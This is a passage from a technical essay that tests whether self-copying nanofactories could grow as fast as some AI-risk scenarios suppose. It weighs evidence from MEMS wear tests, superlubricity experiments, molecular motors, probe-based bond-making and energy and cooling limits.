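Tanner and colleagues explain the numbers with a simple model. The volume of silicon that rubs off is proportional to the contact force F and the sliding distance, which is 2πr per turn for a pin of radius r. The engine stops once a critical volume V has moved from one surface to the other, so the number of revolutions to failure is proportional to V/(rF). They estimate V as the volume of the smallest lump that could weld across the gap and hold the pin still. On a pin two micrometres thick, that lump is about 50 nanometres wide. The model reproduces the short lifetimes near resonance, where forces are higher. Tanner and colleagues describe it as having no adjustable parameters, but their better fit uses a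 wear constant about a fifth of their first estimate, and published values of that constant vary by orders of magnitude.

In the same model, shrinking the engine at constant stress leaves V/(rF) unchanged, because F scales as L², V as L³ and r as L. A smaller engine therefore lasts the same number of revolutions but wears out in less time, as the wear-life law predicts. Adhesion could reduce the number of revolutions, because for rounded parts it scales only as L and so makes up a growing share of the contact force as the engine shrinks. If adhesion dominated and an engine could still lose only a fixed share of its material, revolutions to failure would fall in proportion to L.

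Humidity affected how the microengines failed more than how long they lasted. In *The Effect of Humidity on the Reliability of a Surface Micromachined Microengine*, Tanner, Walraven and colleagues tested coated engines at six humidity levels from 1.8 to 68 per cent, driving them with five times the necessary force to speed up wear. Median life was fairly flat except in the driest air, where it was longer, apparently because heavy wear removed the bumps that would otherwise have jammed the gear. The pin wore through in 55 per cent of failures at that level. One engine shed little debris in 862,000 revolutions at 39 per cent humidity, while another at 1.8 per cent threw slivers of oxidised silicon over its gear and surroundings in 742,000. Damp air may form a lubricating film on silicon, so the dry conditions that prevent sticking also speed up wear.

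Design and speed matter far more than humidity. In early engines, one drive clamped during part of each turn, which increased the force on the pin. Sandia's engineers corrected this in a later design. The new engines still lasted only about 100,000 revolutions near resonance, but most survived more than a billion when run at around 500 revolutions a second. Even so, the Sandia report's first recommendation for moving parts is to prevent wear, partly by having as few rubbing surfaces as possible.

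Researchers first demonstrated a rotating electrostatic micromotor in 1988, but such motors still wear out too quickly to be sold commercially, according to *100 km wear-free sliding* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Most commercial MEMS, such as motion sensors and radio switches, therefore move by bending or twisting a beam, which avoids rubbing but usually allows only very small movements.

### A device whose parts touch trillions of times

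The digital micromirror device, which Texas Instruments invented in 1987 and sells for projectors, shows that microscale parts can last even when they touch. Each chip has hundreds of thousands of aluminium mirrors about 16 micrometres wide. Each mirror tilts ten degrees to either side on a thin hinge until its tip lands on a stop.

Michael Douglass of Texas Instruments reports that the mirrors in the Digital Micromirror Device (DMD) at first stuck too firmly for a reliable product. In *Lifetime Estimates and Unique Failure Mechanisms of the Digital Micromirror Device (DMD)*, he explains that the engineers gave each mirror springy tips that bend on landing and push it off again when the voltage drops. They also coated the landing surface, sealed the chip in a controlled atmosphere and used a voltage pulse to shake the mirrors free. Douglass's *DMD reliability* (2003) reports that nine chips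 had been running since December 1995, and that their mirrors had each completed more than three trillion cycles with no broken hinges.

The hinges' small size helped them resist fatigue. Calculations based on ordinary aluminium had suggested that they might crack, but the hinge metal is only one crystal grain thick, so the defects that cause cracks escape to the surface before they can build up.

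The mirrors are a strong counterexample to the claim that surface forces must stop small machines from working, but they land and lift off without rubbing, carry nothing, and repeat one short movement. The solution also took years to find. When full-scale development began in 1992, the chips lasted about 100 hours at 65 °C.

### Work done before failure

A life of three minutes may be long enough for the shrunken factory to copy itself, because it needs only 30 seconds to make its own mass. Whether a machine can copy itself depends on how much it makes before it fails. In the running example, a machine of any size needs about 32 million cycles to make its own mass. If it fails after N cycles, it makes n = N/(32 million) times its own mass.

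When n is less than one, the machines wear out faster than they can replace themselves, and the factory shrinks. When n is above one, some of the output goes into replacements, and the doubling time becomes 0.69T/(1 − 1/n), where T is the own-mass time. The table counts one revolution or one mirror cycle as one factory cycle, which is crude but good enough for differences this large.

| Mechanism | Cycles before failure | Own masses made | Doubling time if T is 30 seconds |
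|---|---|---|---|
| Microengine at resonance, median | 290,000 | 0.009 | never doubles |
| Microengine at 860 a second, stronger group | 908 million | 29 | 22 seconds |
| Micromirror | over 3 trillion | over 95,000 | 21 seconds |

Measuring a machine's life in seconds would be misleading. A machine that fails after 290,000 cycles lasts more than three days at one cycle a second and about 0.3 seconds at a million cycles a second, but in both cases it makes less than one per cent of its own mass. Running machines more slowly can therefore make a factory grow faster if it lets them complete more cycles before they fail. If the factory slowed its machines by the same proportion as a microengine slowed from 1,720 to 500 revolutions a second, the time it takes to make its own mass would rise from 30 seconds to a little under two minutes. If its machines then lasted a billion cycles, it would grow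 instead of wearing away.

The factory could also replace only the worn parts. If pins and bearings made up half a per cent of each machine's mass, replacing them every 290,000 cycles would use about half of the factory's output. The factory would still grow, a little less than half as fast, but it would need a way to fit new pins three times a second and clear away the debris.

### Surfaces that slide without locking

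Drexler's designs avoid rough silicon. Their bearings have atomically smooth surfaces that stay in contact as they slide, so the motor doesn't have to pull them apart. The best evidence that such surfaces can work is structural superlubricity, which is very low friction between two clean crystal surfaces whose atomic patterns don't match.

Two identical crystal surfaces can lock together like stacked egg trays, with the bumps of one in the hollows of the other. If one surface is turned slightly, the bumps no longer fit, and as it slides some atoms climb while others descend, so the sideways forces largely cancel. Meyer and Gnecco (2014), in *Superlubricity on the nanometer scale*, describe a 2004 experiment in which researchers dragged a graphite flake a few nanometres wide across graphite. Friction was high when the two patterns lined up, which happens every 60 degrees, and very low at angles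 in between.

In a 2013 experiment, Jiarui Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested the effect at high speed. They used a tungsten tip to push aside the top of a graphite block a few micrometres wide, then let go. Van der Waals forces pulled the displaced layer back at up to 25 metres a second (Rini 2013, *Slip Sliding Away*). That was more than a million times faster than in earlier superlubricity experiments, and 25 times the speed the running case requires. Meyer and Gnecco calculate that 25 metres a second is close to the maximum possible without friction. They add that some flakes returned at a slower, steady speed that depended on temperature, most probably because of defects at their edges.

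Peng and colleagues tested wear by sliding a graphite flake four micrometres wide against a spinning disk coated with diamond-like carbon. After 12 hours at 2.5 metres a second in ordinary air, a distance of 108 kilometres, they found no damage to either surface. A machine a micrometre across whose bearings slide one micrometre per cycle needs about 32 metres of sliding to make its own mass, but the median Sandia pin at resonance failed after less than two metres.

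### Larger contacts, heavier loads and first devices

*Structural lubricity in soft and hard matter systems* (Vanossi, Bechinger and Urbakh, 2020) lists several things that can end superlubricity: a flake's tendency to rotate back into the locked position, flexible edges, boundaries between crystal grains, dirt and heavy loads. Pairing graphite with a different crystal, such as boron nitride, avoids the locking because their atomic patterns never match exactly. Oo, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of dirt in *Persistence of Structural Lubricity on Contaminated Graphite* by sliding tiny gold islands over graphite in air. Friction dropped tenfold soon after sliding started, then rose again after the islands had rested for half an hour. This effect had mostly disappeared a few weeks after the samples were made.

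Theory also predicted that superlubricity would fail in larger contacts, because flexible surfaces could shift locally into alignment. For graphite, the predicted limit was one or two micrometres. Han, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Observation of robust macroscale structural superlubricity*, found low friction in a single contact 0.2 millimetres wide, about a hundred times that limit. In a contact half as wide, friction was about five millionths of a newton under a load of half a newton, and it barely changed with load. When they rotated one of the larger sliders into alignment, it locked so firmly that their apparatus could not move it.

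Making these contacts took near-perfect graphite crystals, lithography and a fast pull with a silicone stamp to expose a clean face. A self-copying factory would have to make such surfaces for itself. Roughness and wear still severely limit contact size in ordinary materials, according to *Directional commensurability stabilizes structural superlubricity in patterned mesoscale interfaces* (Ho, Li and colleagues, 2026). They propose a patterned surface that keeps friction low under heavier loads, as long as the slider moves in particular directions.

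Working devices are at an early stage. *Electrostatic in-plane structural superlubric actuator* (Huang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a device in which voltages move an unanchored graphite flake back and forth along silicon dioxide tracks. The flake travels up to 82 per cent of its own width, and the researchers saw no wear after more than 10,000 cycles. That is enough to show the idea works, but a machine in the running case needs about 3,000 times as many cycles to make its own mass. Laoyaoba, a Chinese trade news site, reports that the Tsinghua group has prototypes of radio switches, micromotors and generators, but that making the materials and integrating them into products remain obstacles.

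Superlubric friction scales less favourably for tiny machines. Han and colleagues found that it grows as contact area to the power 0.39, so friction per unit area rises as the contact shrinks. Extending their result to a contact one micrometre square gives about 140 nanonewtons, although this is far outside the range they measured. The friction per unit area that Peng and colleagues measured gives about 20 nanonewtons for the same contact. The electrostatic motor of the same size pulls with 44 nanonewtons, so its bearings would probably need to be much smaller than its electrodes.

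### Drexler and Jones on friction

In chapter 10 of *Nanosystems*, Drexler argues that dry bearings could work because atomically smooth diamond surfaces should slide with very little friction. The physicist Richard Jones warned in *Physics World* that strong surface forces might make the moving parts of nanoscale devices stick together and seize up, and Drexler complained that Jones had not studied the chapter. Jones replied on his blog, Soft Machines, that his warning concerned devices that engineers carve with chip-making methods, not Drexler's. But he also held that *Nanosystems* substantially underestimates friction and energy loss at the nanoscale, though he left the technical argument for later. He allowed that Drexler's machines might work at three degrees above absolute zero in a very high vacuum, and a reader objected that Drexler had done his calculations for room temperature.

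The measurements support Drexler on whether parts would seize. Clean graphite surfaces slide at room temperature, in air, without sticking or visible wear. Nested carbon nanotubes are even closer to his design, and Meyer and Gnecco report that they showed no wear after sliding in and out of each other like a telescope many times. The Sandia tests support Jones's warning about carved silicon, but Drexler's design does not use it.

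Energy loss is harder to settle because most experiments measured friction at very low speeds. Han and colleagues slid their graphite at ten millionths of a metre a second. *Structural Superlubricity at High Sliding Speeds under Ambient Conditions* (2024) found little change in friction up to about 100 millionths, still 10,000 times slower than the running case. Peng and colleagues ran their wear test at 2.5 metres a second but measured friction at less than two millionths. The best evidence at high speed is the 2013 graphite experiment, where the fastest flakes support Drexler's expectation of low drag and the slower ones show how much a few defects can matter. All of these tests slid graphite on another surface, not diamond on diamond. The most direct test would measure the energy lost per turn by a diamond bearing a few nanometres across, with its surfaces moving at around a metre a second.

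## Check what molecular machines can do

The dry diamond machinery in Drexler's designs has not been built, but cells contain many working machines of about the same size. They provide a test of the constant-speed law at the nanometre scale. An arm a metre long that moves at a metre a second completes about one cycle a second. If the law holds, a machine 10 nanometres across should complete about 100 million cycles a second.

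Kinesin, the cargo-hauling protein that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, is roughly that size and takes about 200 steps a second at most. Only fast kinesins reach that rate. In *A kinetic dissection of the fast and superprocessive kinesin-3 KIF1A*, Zaniewski, Gicking and colleagues (2021) tracked a nerve-cell kinesin called KIF1A at 1.77 micrometres a second, or about 220 steps of eight nanometres. The best-studied kind, kinesin-1, moves at 0.6 to 1.0 micrometres a second, or 75 to 125 steps, according to *Kinesin motor proteins as host factors regulating viral infection*. Kinesins are therefore about half a million to a million times slower than the law predicts.

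### Why kinesin falls short

Kinesin walks along a protein fibre on two heads, using one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for each step. Cross (2016) describes the cycle in *Mechanochemistry of the kinesin‐1 ATPase*. One head grips the fibre while the other hangs free, and the motor stays this way until an ATP molecule binds to the gripping head. That head closes around the ATP and splits it. The free head then binds to the next site on the fibre and releases its own spent fuel, and the rear head lets go.

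The walking speed follows from the chemistry. *Coupling of kinesin ATP turnover to translocation and microtubule regulation* gives it as 2 × 8 nanometres × the number of ATP molecules each head splits per second. Zaniewski and colleagues tested this directly by giving KIF1A a substitute fuel that splits slowly. On the same track, it slowed to 92 nanometres a second, about a nineteenth of its normal speed.

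Kinesin also slows when its fuel, ATP, is scarce. At one micromole of ATP per litre, it takes only about 3.3 steps a second, according to *Navigation Strategies of Motor Proteins on Decorated Tracks*, because it spends most of its time waiting for an ATP molecule to arrive. ATP in cells is at least a thousand times as concentrated, which is enough to supply thousands of steps a second. Zaniewski and colleagues ruled out ATP arrival as the slowest step in KIF1A and concluded that the slowest step is the free head's attachment to the fibre.

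High-speed tracking in *Single-Nanoparticle Tracking with Angstrom Localization Precision and Microsecond Time Resolution* shows that the free head, which cannot propel itself to the next site, moves at random until it binds. A loose protein of that size would diffuse the necessary 16 nanometres in about a microsecond, but a whole step takes 4.5 milliseconds. The head presumably spends most of that time arriving at the wrong place or angle and trying again. *Kinetic regulation of kinesin’s two motor domains coordinates its stepping along microtubules* explains that the two heads must also stay out of step with each other, because a motor that released both would drift away from its track.

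Drag explains only a small part of the shortfall. Pulling a 10-nanometre ball through water at a metre a second takes about 90 trillionths of a newton, and kinesin can exert only six or seven. Each eight-nanometre step at that speed would use the energy of about eight ATP molecules, but kinesin uses only one per step. Drag and fuel would therefore keep kinesin below about a tenth of a metre a second even if its chemistry were instantaneous, but that limit is still some 50,000 times its real speed.

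Kinesin also cannot coast from one step to the next. According to a calculation in *Toward the design principles of molecular machines* (2017), a bacterium that stopped swimming would coast about a hundredth of a nanometre, less than the width of an atom. Smaller machines, such as kinesin, coast even less.

### Faster natural machines

Some machines in nature work faster than kinesin. The table compares the rates of several natural machines with the rates predicted by the constant-speed law, taken here as one metre per second divided by the machine's width. The widths, and the rates for ATP synthase and carbonic anhydrase, are round textbook figures.

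| Machine | Width | Cycles a second | Predicted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinesin-1 | 10 nm | about 100 steps | 100 million | 1,000,000 |
| ATP synthase | 10 nm | about 100 turns | 100 million | 1,000,000 |
| KIF1A | 10 nm | 220 steps | 100 million | 450,000 |
| Bacterial flagellar motor | 45 nm | up to 830 turns | 22 million | 27,000 |
| Carbonic anhydrase | 5 nm | about 1 million reactions | 200 million | 200 |

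ATP synthase is a rotary machine that makes three ATP molecules per turn. The flagellar motor turns the corkscrew tails that bacteria swim with. Xue, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A Delicate Nanoscale Motor Made by Nature*, give its top speed as 50,000 turns a minute. Its chemistry also determines its speed. *Load- and polysaccharide-dependent activation of the Na+-type MotPS stator* reports that in the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the motor reaches about 200 turns a second with one kind of driving unit and only 50 with another. The two units push equally hard, but the second takes four times as long to complete its cycle.

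Carbonic anhydrase, the enzyme that combines carbon dioxide with water, comes closest to matching the law. But it only shifts a few atoms by a fraction of a nanometre and transports nothing, so its rate is weak evidence for the same reason a MEMS resonator's is. The fastest transport comes from myosin, the protein that drives muscle. *Discovery of ultrafast myosin, its amino acid sequence, and structural features* describes a version from the alga *Chara* that moves its filaments at 60 micrometres a second. That is at least 60 times as fast as kinesin-1, but 17,000 times slower than the running case requires.

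Slow cycles do not rule out rapid copying when a machine has very little mass, as with Drexler's smallest assembler. A diamond cube 10 nanometres wide contains about 180,000 atoms. A machine of that mass that added one atom per cycle would build its own mass in 13 minutes at KIF1A's pace, or in three minutes at a thousand cycles a second.

In the running example, machines like these would have to make the pieces that the micrometre-sized machines assemble. If they ran at a thousand cycles a second and made up a tenth of the factory, the factory's own-mass time would be at least half an hour, compared with the 30 seconds that the scaling law alone predicts. At a million cycles a second, they could achieve 30 seconds while making up less than one per cent of the factory. The speed of the chemical steps therefore matters more at this scale than the speed of the arms.

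### Machines that people have designed

Engineers can fold DNA into chosen shapes, a technique called DNA origami, and make the shapes move. Many of these devices work by strand displacement, in which one strand pushes another off a third. *Engineering DNA-based cytoskeletons for synthetic cells* puts the rate at about once a minute and the speed of a well-designed DNA walker at about 100 nanometres a minute. Enzymes speed these devices up a little. *DNA-Based Molecular Machines*, a review of biosensing devices, compares DNA tweezers that take ten minutes to open and close with a version that uses a DNA-based catalyst and takes a minute and a half.

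One of the best recent results came from Takanori Harashima, Akihiro Otomo and Ryota Iino in Japan. Their motor is a gold particle covered in DNA strands, which stick to a surface coated with matching RNA. An enzyme cuts the RNA wherever the two have paired, so the particle can move only towards fresh RNA. *Can DNA-nanoparticle motors get up to speed with motor proteins?* (Institute for Molecular Science, 2025) reports that the motor paused for up to 70 seconds at a time until an enzyme arrived. Adding more enzyme shortened the pauses to about 0.2 seconds.

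The faster motor fell off its track sooner because the enzyme was cutting the old attachments before new ones could form. A project report for JST, Japan's science and technology agency, gives a run of about 600 nanometres at 100 nanometres a second, compared with about three micrometres at 10 nanometres a second. The team then redesigned the DNA so that it paired 3.8 times as fast, and the motor covered three micrometres at 30 nanometres a second. JST calls this a record for nanosized artificial motors. Iino (2026) compares the motor with chitinase, a slow protein motor that digests a fibre while crawling along it, and adds that the group is still working on strictly one-way motion. Kinesin-1 is at least 20 times faster. The team increased the motor's speed without changing its size, by finding the slowest chemical step and then the next slowest.

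Synthetic motors much smaller than these turn more slowly still. *A Catalysis-Driven Dual Molecular Motor* describes a molecule that rotates as it consumes a chemical fuel. At its fastest it turned once every two minutes, and it sustained one turn every four minutes for 100 minutes. The researchers describe the sustained rate as the fastest that anyone had measured in an artificial small-molecule motor. They could make it turn the right way more than eleven times out of twelve, but then each turn took several hours. Light-driven motor molecules from Ben Feringa's laboratory have internal steps fast enough for millions of turns a second, but they would reach that rate only if each molecule absorbed light often enough.

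Programmable assembly is at a similar stage. In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester built a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a thread, collects amino acids from it and joins them in order. It takes hours to form each bond, while a bacterial ribosome forms about twenty a second.

Devices powered and timed from outside do better. In 2018 Friedrich Simmel's group in Munich used electric fields to steer a DNA arm on a 55-nanometre plate, switching it between positions within milliseconds. In *A DNA origami rotary ratchet motor* (2022), Pumm, Engelen and colleagues used an alternating field to turn a DNA rotor at up to 250 turns a minute. Other groups are trying to remove the outside control. *A tunable autonomous RNA-fueled micro-engine* (2026) describes a hinged engine made of DNA rods 410 nanometres long. A strand of RNA folds the engine, which springs open when an enzyme cuts the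 strand. *Integration of a Synthetic Molecular Motor Into a Rotary DNA Nanostructure* (2025) describes how to build a small synthetic motor into a larger DNA machine.

### Making bonds with a probe

Mechanosynthesis experiments use the sharp tips of scanning probes. In an early demonstration in 1999, Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee picked up a carbon monoxide molecule with the tip, carried it to an iron atom on a silver surface and bonded the two. They worked at 13 degrees above absolute zero and used electric current to grip and release the molecule. *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?* (Scott, 2005) records a Nottingham debate in which David Forrest of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing cited the result as proof of positional assembly. In 2003 a group in Osaka removed and replaced chosen silicon atoms with mechanical force alone.

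Diamond, the material at the centre of Drexler's designs, is much harder to work with. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, joined a collaboration led by Freitas and Merkle to try working with it. After ten months his group had only a few poor images of the surface. A damaged tip was one of the main problems. An experimenter working on silicon can restore a tip with a voltage pulse or a gentle push into the surface, but on diamond the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. The group switched to silicon and flipped surface atoms back and forth by force.

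Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. He added that picking up an atom and letting it go is much harder than sliding it along a surface. Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, reported progress on the tip problem in 2025. They stood purpose-made molecules on a silicon surface and used them both to image the tip and to pull hydrogen atoms off it.

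These experiments show that people can make chosen bonds by controlling position. They give little evidence of how fast a molecular factory would run, because most of the time on a bench-sized instrument goes to positioning and repairing the tip and checking the result. A factory would need tools that are ready for reuse after every cycle, and Moriarty's experience suggests this could be harder to achieve than fast bond-making.

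### Thermal noise and floppy arms

An arm that places atoms also has to hold still. Its thermal jitter has a typical size of

σ = √(k_B T / k)

where T is the absolute temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and k is the arm's stiffness. A square arm of length L and thickness w, fixed at one end, has a sideways stiffness of

k = E w⁴ / (4L³)

where E measures the stiffness of the material. The table applies this to arms 10 nanometres long at room temperature. It assumes that neighbouring atomic sites are a quarter of a nanometre apart, and gives the chance that the arm's tip is more than halfway to a neighbour at any moment.

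| Arm | Stiffness | Typical error | Chance of being nearer the wrong site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, 3 nm thick | 20 N/m | 0.014 nm | negligible |
| Diamond, 1 nm thick | 0.25 N/m | 0.13 nm | 1 in 3 |
| Stiff protein, 3 nm thick | 0.04 N/m | 0.32 nm | 7 in 10 |

The thick diamond arm has the stiffness Drexler asks for. A protein or DNA arm of the same shape would miss its target most of the time. Even diamond arms fail if they are thin, so an atom-placing machine has to be stocky, and the extra mass lengthens the time it takes to place its own mass in atoms.

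Cells can place atoms accurately with floppy machines because the machines do not rely on holding still. An enzyme surrounds its target molecule with a pocket that fits it, and molecules that do not fit soon drift out. Jones argued at the Nottingham debate that biology uses the jitter that a mechanical engineer would try to suppress. In a muscle, for example, collisions with the surrounding water supply the motion that changes the protein's shape. This method takes time because the machine must wait for the right collision, as kinesin's free head does.

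### The case for dry machinery and Smalley's objection

In the 2003 exchange with Smalley that Baum introduced, Drexler proposes to avoid both the waiting and the water by using conveyors and positioning devices to bring reactive molecules together in a vacuum. Once a device holds two molecules in the right alignment, their own vibrations make them collide more than a trillion times a second. He concludes that well-chosen reactions could run a million times a second, about as reliably as switching in a computer.

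That rate is a hundred times below what the constant-speed law gives for a 10-nanometre arm, and Drexler derives it from the theory of chemical reactions. The rate of a simple reaction is roughly

(k_B T / h) × e^(−B / k_B T)

where h is Planck's constant and B is the energy barrier that the molecules must cross. The first factor is about six trillion a second at room temperature. If a device has a microsecond for each reaction and may fail only once in 10^15 attempts, the barrier must be below about 30 kilojoules per mole. A reaction that takes an hour at room temperature has a barrier of more than 90, and every six kilojoules per mole changes the rate about tenfold.

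Drexler's molecular arms could speed up reactions by pushing. A force of a billionth of a newton acting over a tenth of a nanometre supplies about 60 kilojoules per mole. In the best case, that is enough to make a reaction that normally takes an hour meet his target. But pushing can also speed up unwanted reactions.

Smalley's objection concerned those unwanted reactions. He had earlier argued that a machine would need many "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler replied that his designs have no such fingers and position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, much as an enzyme does. Smalley responded that enzymes need water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology. For that reason he doubted that a mechanical arm could perform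 more than a short list of reactions.

His claim about water was too strong. Chemists have run enzymes in nearly dry organic solvents since the 1980s, although usually far more slowly. On Soft Machines, Jones conceded that Smalley had not delivered the decisive refutation sceptics hoped for. The point about the short list of reactions remains serious, but it limits what a factory could make, and so whether it could copy itself, more than how fast each step would go. It would affect speed only if those reactions were slow, or if they needed a liquid, which would expose the machine to the same drag as kinesin.

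### Jones's other challenges

Jones gave a more specific list in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. Apart from friction, his challenges were:

- **Surface stability.** Small diamond clusters can rearrange their outer atoms into something like graphite, so a gear designed on a computer might not keep its shape.
- **Thermal noise.** Drexler calculated the jitter of a single arm, but not of a complex machine whose parts and mountings all move.
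- **Motors.** Drexler's electrostatic motor depends on electrons jumping across tiny gaps, and the current changes exponentially with the width of the gap.
- **A clean interior.** The machinery needs an extremely good vacuum, yet it must take in raw materials without letting in water or oxygen.
- **A way to build it.** Jones could not see how to get from soft machinery that works in water to hard machinery that water would ruin.

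The debate about noise led to one about tolerances. Jones noted that an ordinary workshop can machine a one-inch part to within a ten-thousandth of an inch. The same relative accuracy in a 10-nanometre part would be 0.001 nanometres, and even Drexler's stiff arm jitters by 14 times that. Phoenix called the comparison a red herring, since a designer can make one part slightly too large and let the other stretch around it. Jones answered that a tight fit raises the forces between the surfaces, and that only detailed simulation could show whether the result would work. Phoenix is right that small parts don't need the same relative tolerances as large ones, as Feynman's shrinking car already implied, but someone still has to do the calculation for each design, as Jones argued.

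The only speed figures for machinery of this kind come from simulations. At the Nottingham debate, Hall showed a simulated bearing turning about a billion times a second and a simulated gear that transmitted more than 90 per cent of its power. The surface scientist Peter Feibelman asked how far anyone could trust the force models behind such simulations, since in his experience most were terrible without experimental checks. Hall largely agreed, and said he would not rely on the new model he was developing until experiments had tested it.

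Most of Jones's challenges therefore concern feasibility. Those about the motor and the clean interior also concern speed, because a factory's motors and intake limit how fast it can run. Jones wrote in Physics World (2004) that Drexler's approach breaks no physical law, but works against the grain of nanoscale physics and is the least likely to deliver results.

### The critique of "diamondoid bacteria"

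In 2023 a computational physicist posted on an online forum a critique of "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's name for tiny diamond-like replicators. It covers one of the few detailed studies of a tool for building diamond, in which Freitas, Merkle and two colleagues simulated a tip meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In four out of five attempts, the tip pulled the carbon off again when it withdrew, because that took less energy than releasing it. Two loaded tips would also fuse if they met. A later simulation by the same collaboration reported reliable placement.

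The critic thought such nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, but acknowledged that AI could speed up the work. The estimate assumes no intelligence explosion, so it does not cover the case that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about. One commenter made that objection, and gave a million superintelligent systems about a 50% chance of producing some kind of powerful nanofactory, but only a 5% chance of producing a diamond one. Yudkowsky replied that he now preferred to speak of "covalently bonded" bacteria. The exchange is about whether and when someone could build the machines, and doesn't settle how quickly they could copy themselves.

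### Is biology a lower bound?

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* treats the abilities of living things as a minimum and gives examples of engineers doing better. Aircraft carry far more than birds and fly faster, and transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. Freitas's design for an artificial red blood cell, a tiny diamond pressure vessel, would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. These examples show that better materials, larger sizes and electronics can outperform biology, but none of them speeds up a chemical step.

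A dry diamond machine would escape several of kinesin's limits. It would have no water to push through, conveyors could bring its fuel and parts, and a stiff arm would not need to search at random for its target. It would still have to wait for each reaction. Evolution has already made some enzymes so fast that they react with almost every target molecule that bumps into them, so a better enzyme would be no faster unless target molecules reached it at a higher rate.

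However, most natural motors probably run well below their own best speed. *Chara*'s myosin shows that protein can move at least 60 times as fast as kinesin-1. Vilfan and Šarlah (2023), in *Theoretical efficiency limits and speed-efficiency trade-off in myosin motors*, find a trade-off between efficiency and speed, so a motor designed to run where fuel is plentiful could probably go faster than one in a cell that must save fuel. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* (2026) finds that futile backward steps slow the part of ATP synthase that makes ATP, and suggests how changes to its energy barriers could reduce them.

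Yudkowsky and Soares also treat protein's weak internal attractions as a defect. These make protein a poor structural material, but a machine that grips and releases something hundreds of times a second benefits from a weak grip. Zaniewski and colleagues note that a motor with a stronger hold on its track would normally move more slowly. Freitas and Merkle's simulated tip held its carbon too firmly to release it.

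Biology's lower bound also applies to a combination of abilities. An engineered machine might copy itself faster than algae but be unable to live without suppliers, as algae can. Jones thinks life is so well adapted to warm, wet surroundings that designers will find it very hard to beat there, while Drexler's fastest figures assume a sealed, dry interior. The replicators in the AI risk scenarios would need fast, dry machinery inside while operating in open air, rain or blood. Their copying time would then depend on how quickly their walls could let in the right molecules while keeping out all the others.

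## Check energy supply and heat removal

A factory has to supply energy for every kilogram it makes. This sets a limit on copying time that has nothing to do with the size of its machines. Let e be the embodied energy, the energy it takes to make a kilogram of product from its raw materials, and let p be the factory's specific power. A factory of mass M runs on pM watts, so it makes at most pM/e kilograms a second. Its own-mass time is therefore at least

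T = M / (pM/e) = e/p

The real time is longer if machines stand idle or if some of the power goes to anything besides production.

One commenter in an online discussion of automated industry estimates that today's machinery takes about 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram to make and uses 1 to 10 watts per kilogram when it runs. At those rates, machinery would take between four months and three years to make its own mass. The running example, a 1,000-tonne factory that makes its own mass in a year, falls within that range. At 100 MJ per kilogram, it uses about 3 watts per kilogram, or 3 megawatts in all.

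A factory that made its own mass in an hour at the same embodied energy would need about 28 kilowatts per kilogram, roughly the power of a domestic gas boiler for each kilogram. Doing it in 30 seconds would take more than 3 megawatts per kilogram. The constant-speed law implies the same increase in power per kilogram, so it is consistent with the energy limit, but it assumes that each kilogram of machinery can receive a million times as much power and shed a million times as much heat.

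Cooling is probably a tighter limit than the motors. In a passage of *Nanosystems* quoted in Foresight Institute's *More energy*, Drexler calculates that his electrostatic motors could handle more than 10^15 watts per cubic metre. At that density, about 100 cubic metres of motors could handle as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but he adds that cooling would presumably rule out running even one cubic metre steadily.

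### Published figures for self-copying factories

*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) describes a factory that would grow on the Moon, Mercury or an asteroid from local materials, while people guide it and send the most complicated parts from Earth. Nobody has built such a factory, but many of the paper's figures come from existing machines or detailed designs.

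Figures for common materials support an embodied energy of around 100 MJ per kilogram, at least for metals. Aluminium takes 80 MJ per kilogram with a simple form of electrolysis, and steel takes perhaps 20 to 25. Electronics take far more than either.

The figures for power are more favourable than the commenter's. Large nuclear power stations designed for space would weigh 11 to 30 kilograms per kilowatt, or supply 33 to 90 watts per kilogram. If making each kilogram takes 100 MJ, such a station could supply the energy to make its own mass in 13 to 35 days. Metalworking is also quick. A 25-tonne machine that makes thin steel pipe produces its own weight in two days, and machines that make nuts take 10 to 26 days. Shubov estimates 12 to 20 days for the whole chain of about five machines that turns an ingot into a finished part.

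A factory that makes a kilogram a day needs both 13 to 35 kilograms of power station and 12 to 20 kilograms of metalworking machinery, so its own-mass time is 25 to 55 days, before counting mines, smelters, vehicles and buildings. Shubov's figures for a mature colony, which include housing for its people, are closer to the commenter's. The colony has a trillion tonnes of structure and machinery and 5 to 10 million gigawatts of electricity, or 5 to 10 watts per kilogram. At 100 MJ per kilogram, its own-mass time is four to eight months. So 10 watts per kilogram is a fair figure for a complete industry, but a lean one could exceed it without making its machines smaller.

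### How much energy a kilogram takes

For a nanofactory, the embodied energy is very uncertain. Freitas reports Drexler's estimate that building carbon-rich materials releases about 100 MJ of heat per kilogram of product if the designer makes no effort to save energy. If nearly every step were reversible, able to run backwards almost as easily as forwards, the figure could in theory fall to 0.1 MJ per kilogram. Merkle comments that essentially all current proposals waste a great deal of energy.

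Drexler's own nanofactory falls between these extremes because its feedstock is also its fuel. It takes in hydrogen-rich organic molecules and oxygen, keeps the carbon as a diamond-like solid and burns most of the rest. This releases 17 MJ per kilogram of product, of which about 15 can do useful work. The mills, sorting devices and computers turn 3 of those into heat, which leaves a surplus of 12. A machine that makes a kilogram an hour would therefore give off about 800 watts of heat, like a small electric heater, and could export more than 3 kilowatts. Freitas estimates that joining finished parts into larger structures takes about 13 MJ per kilogram, which would use up the surplus.

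The energy limit is much stricter for a factory that takes its carbon from the air than for one supplied with fuel-like chemicals. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond stores about 33 MJ in every kilogram, and no improvement in design can reduce that amount. Drexler's 0.1 MJ covers only the energy a process wastes, so it excludes this stored energy, which an air-fed machine must also collect.

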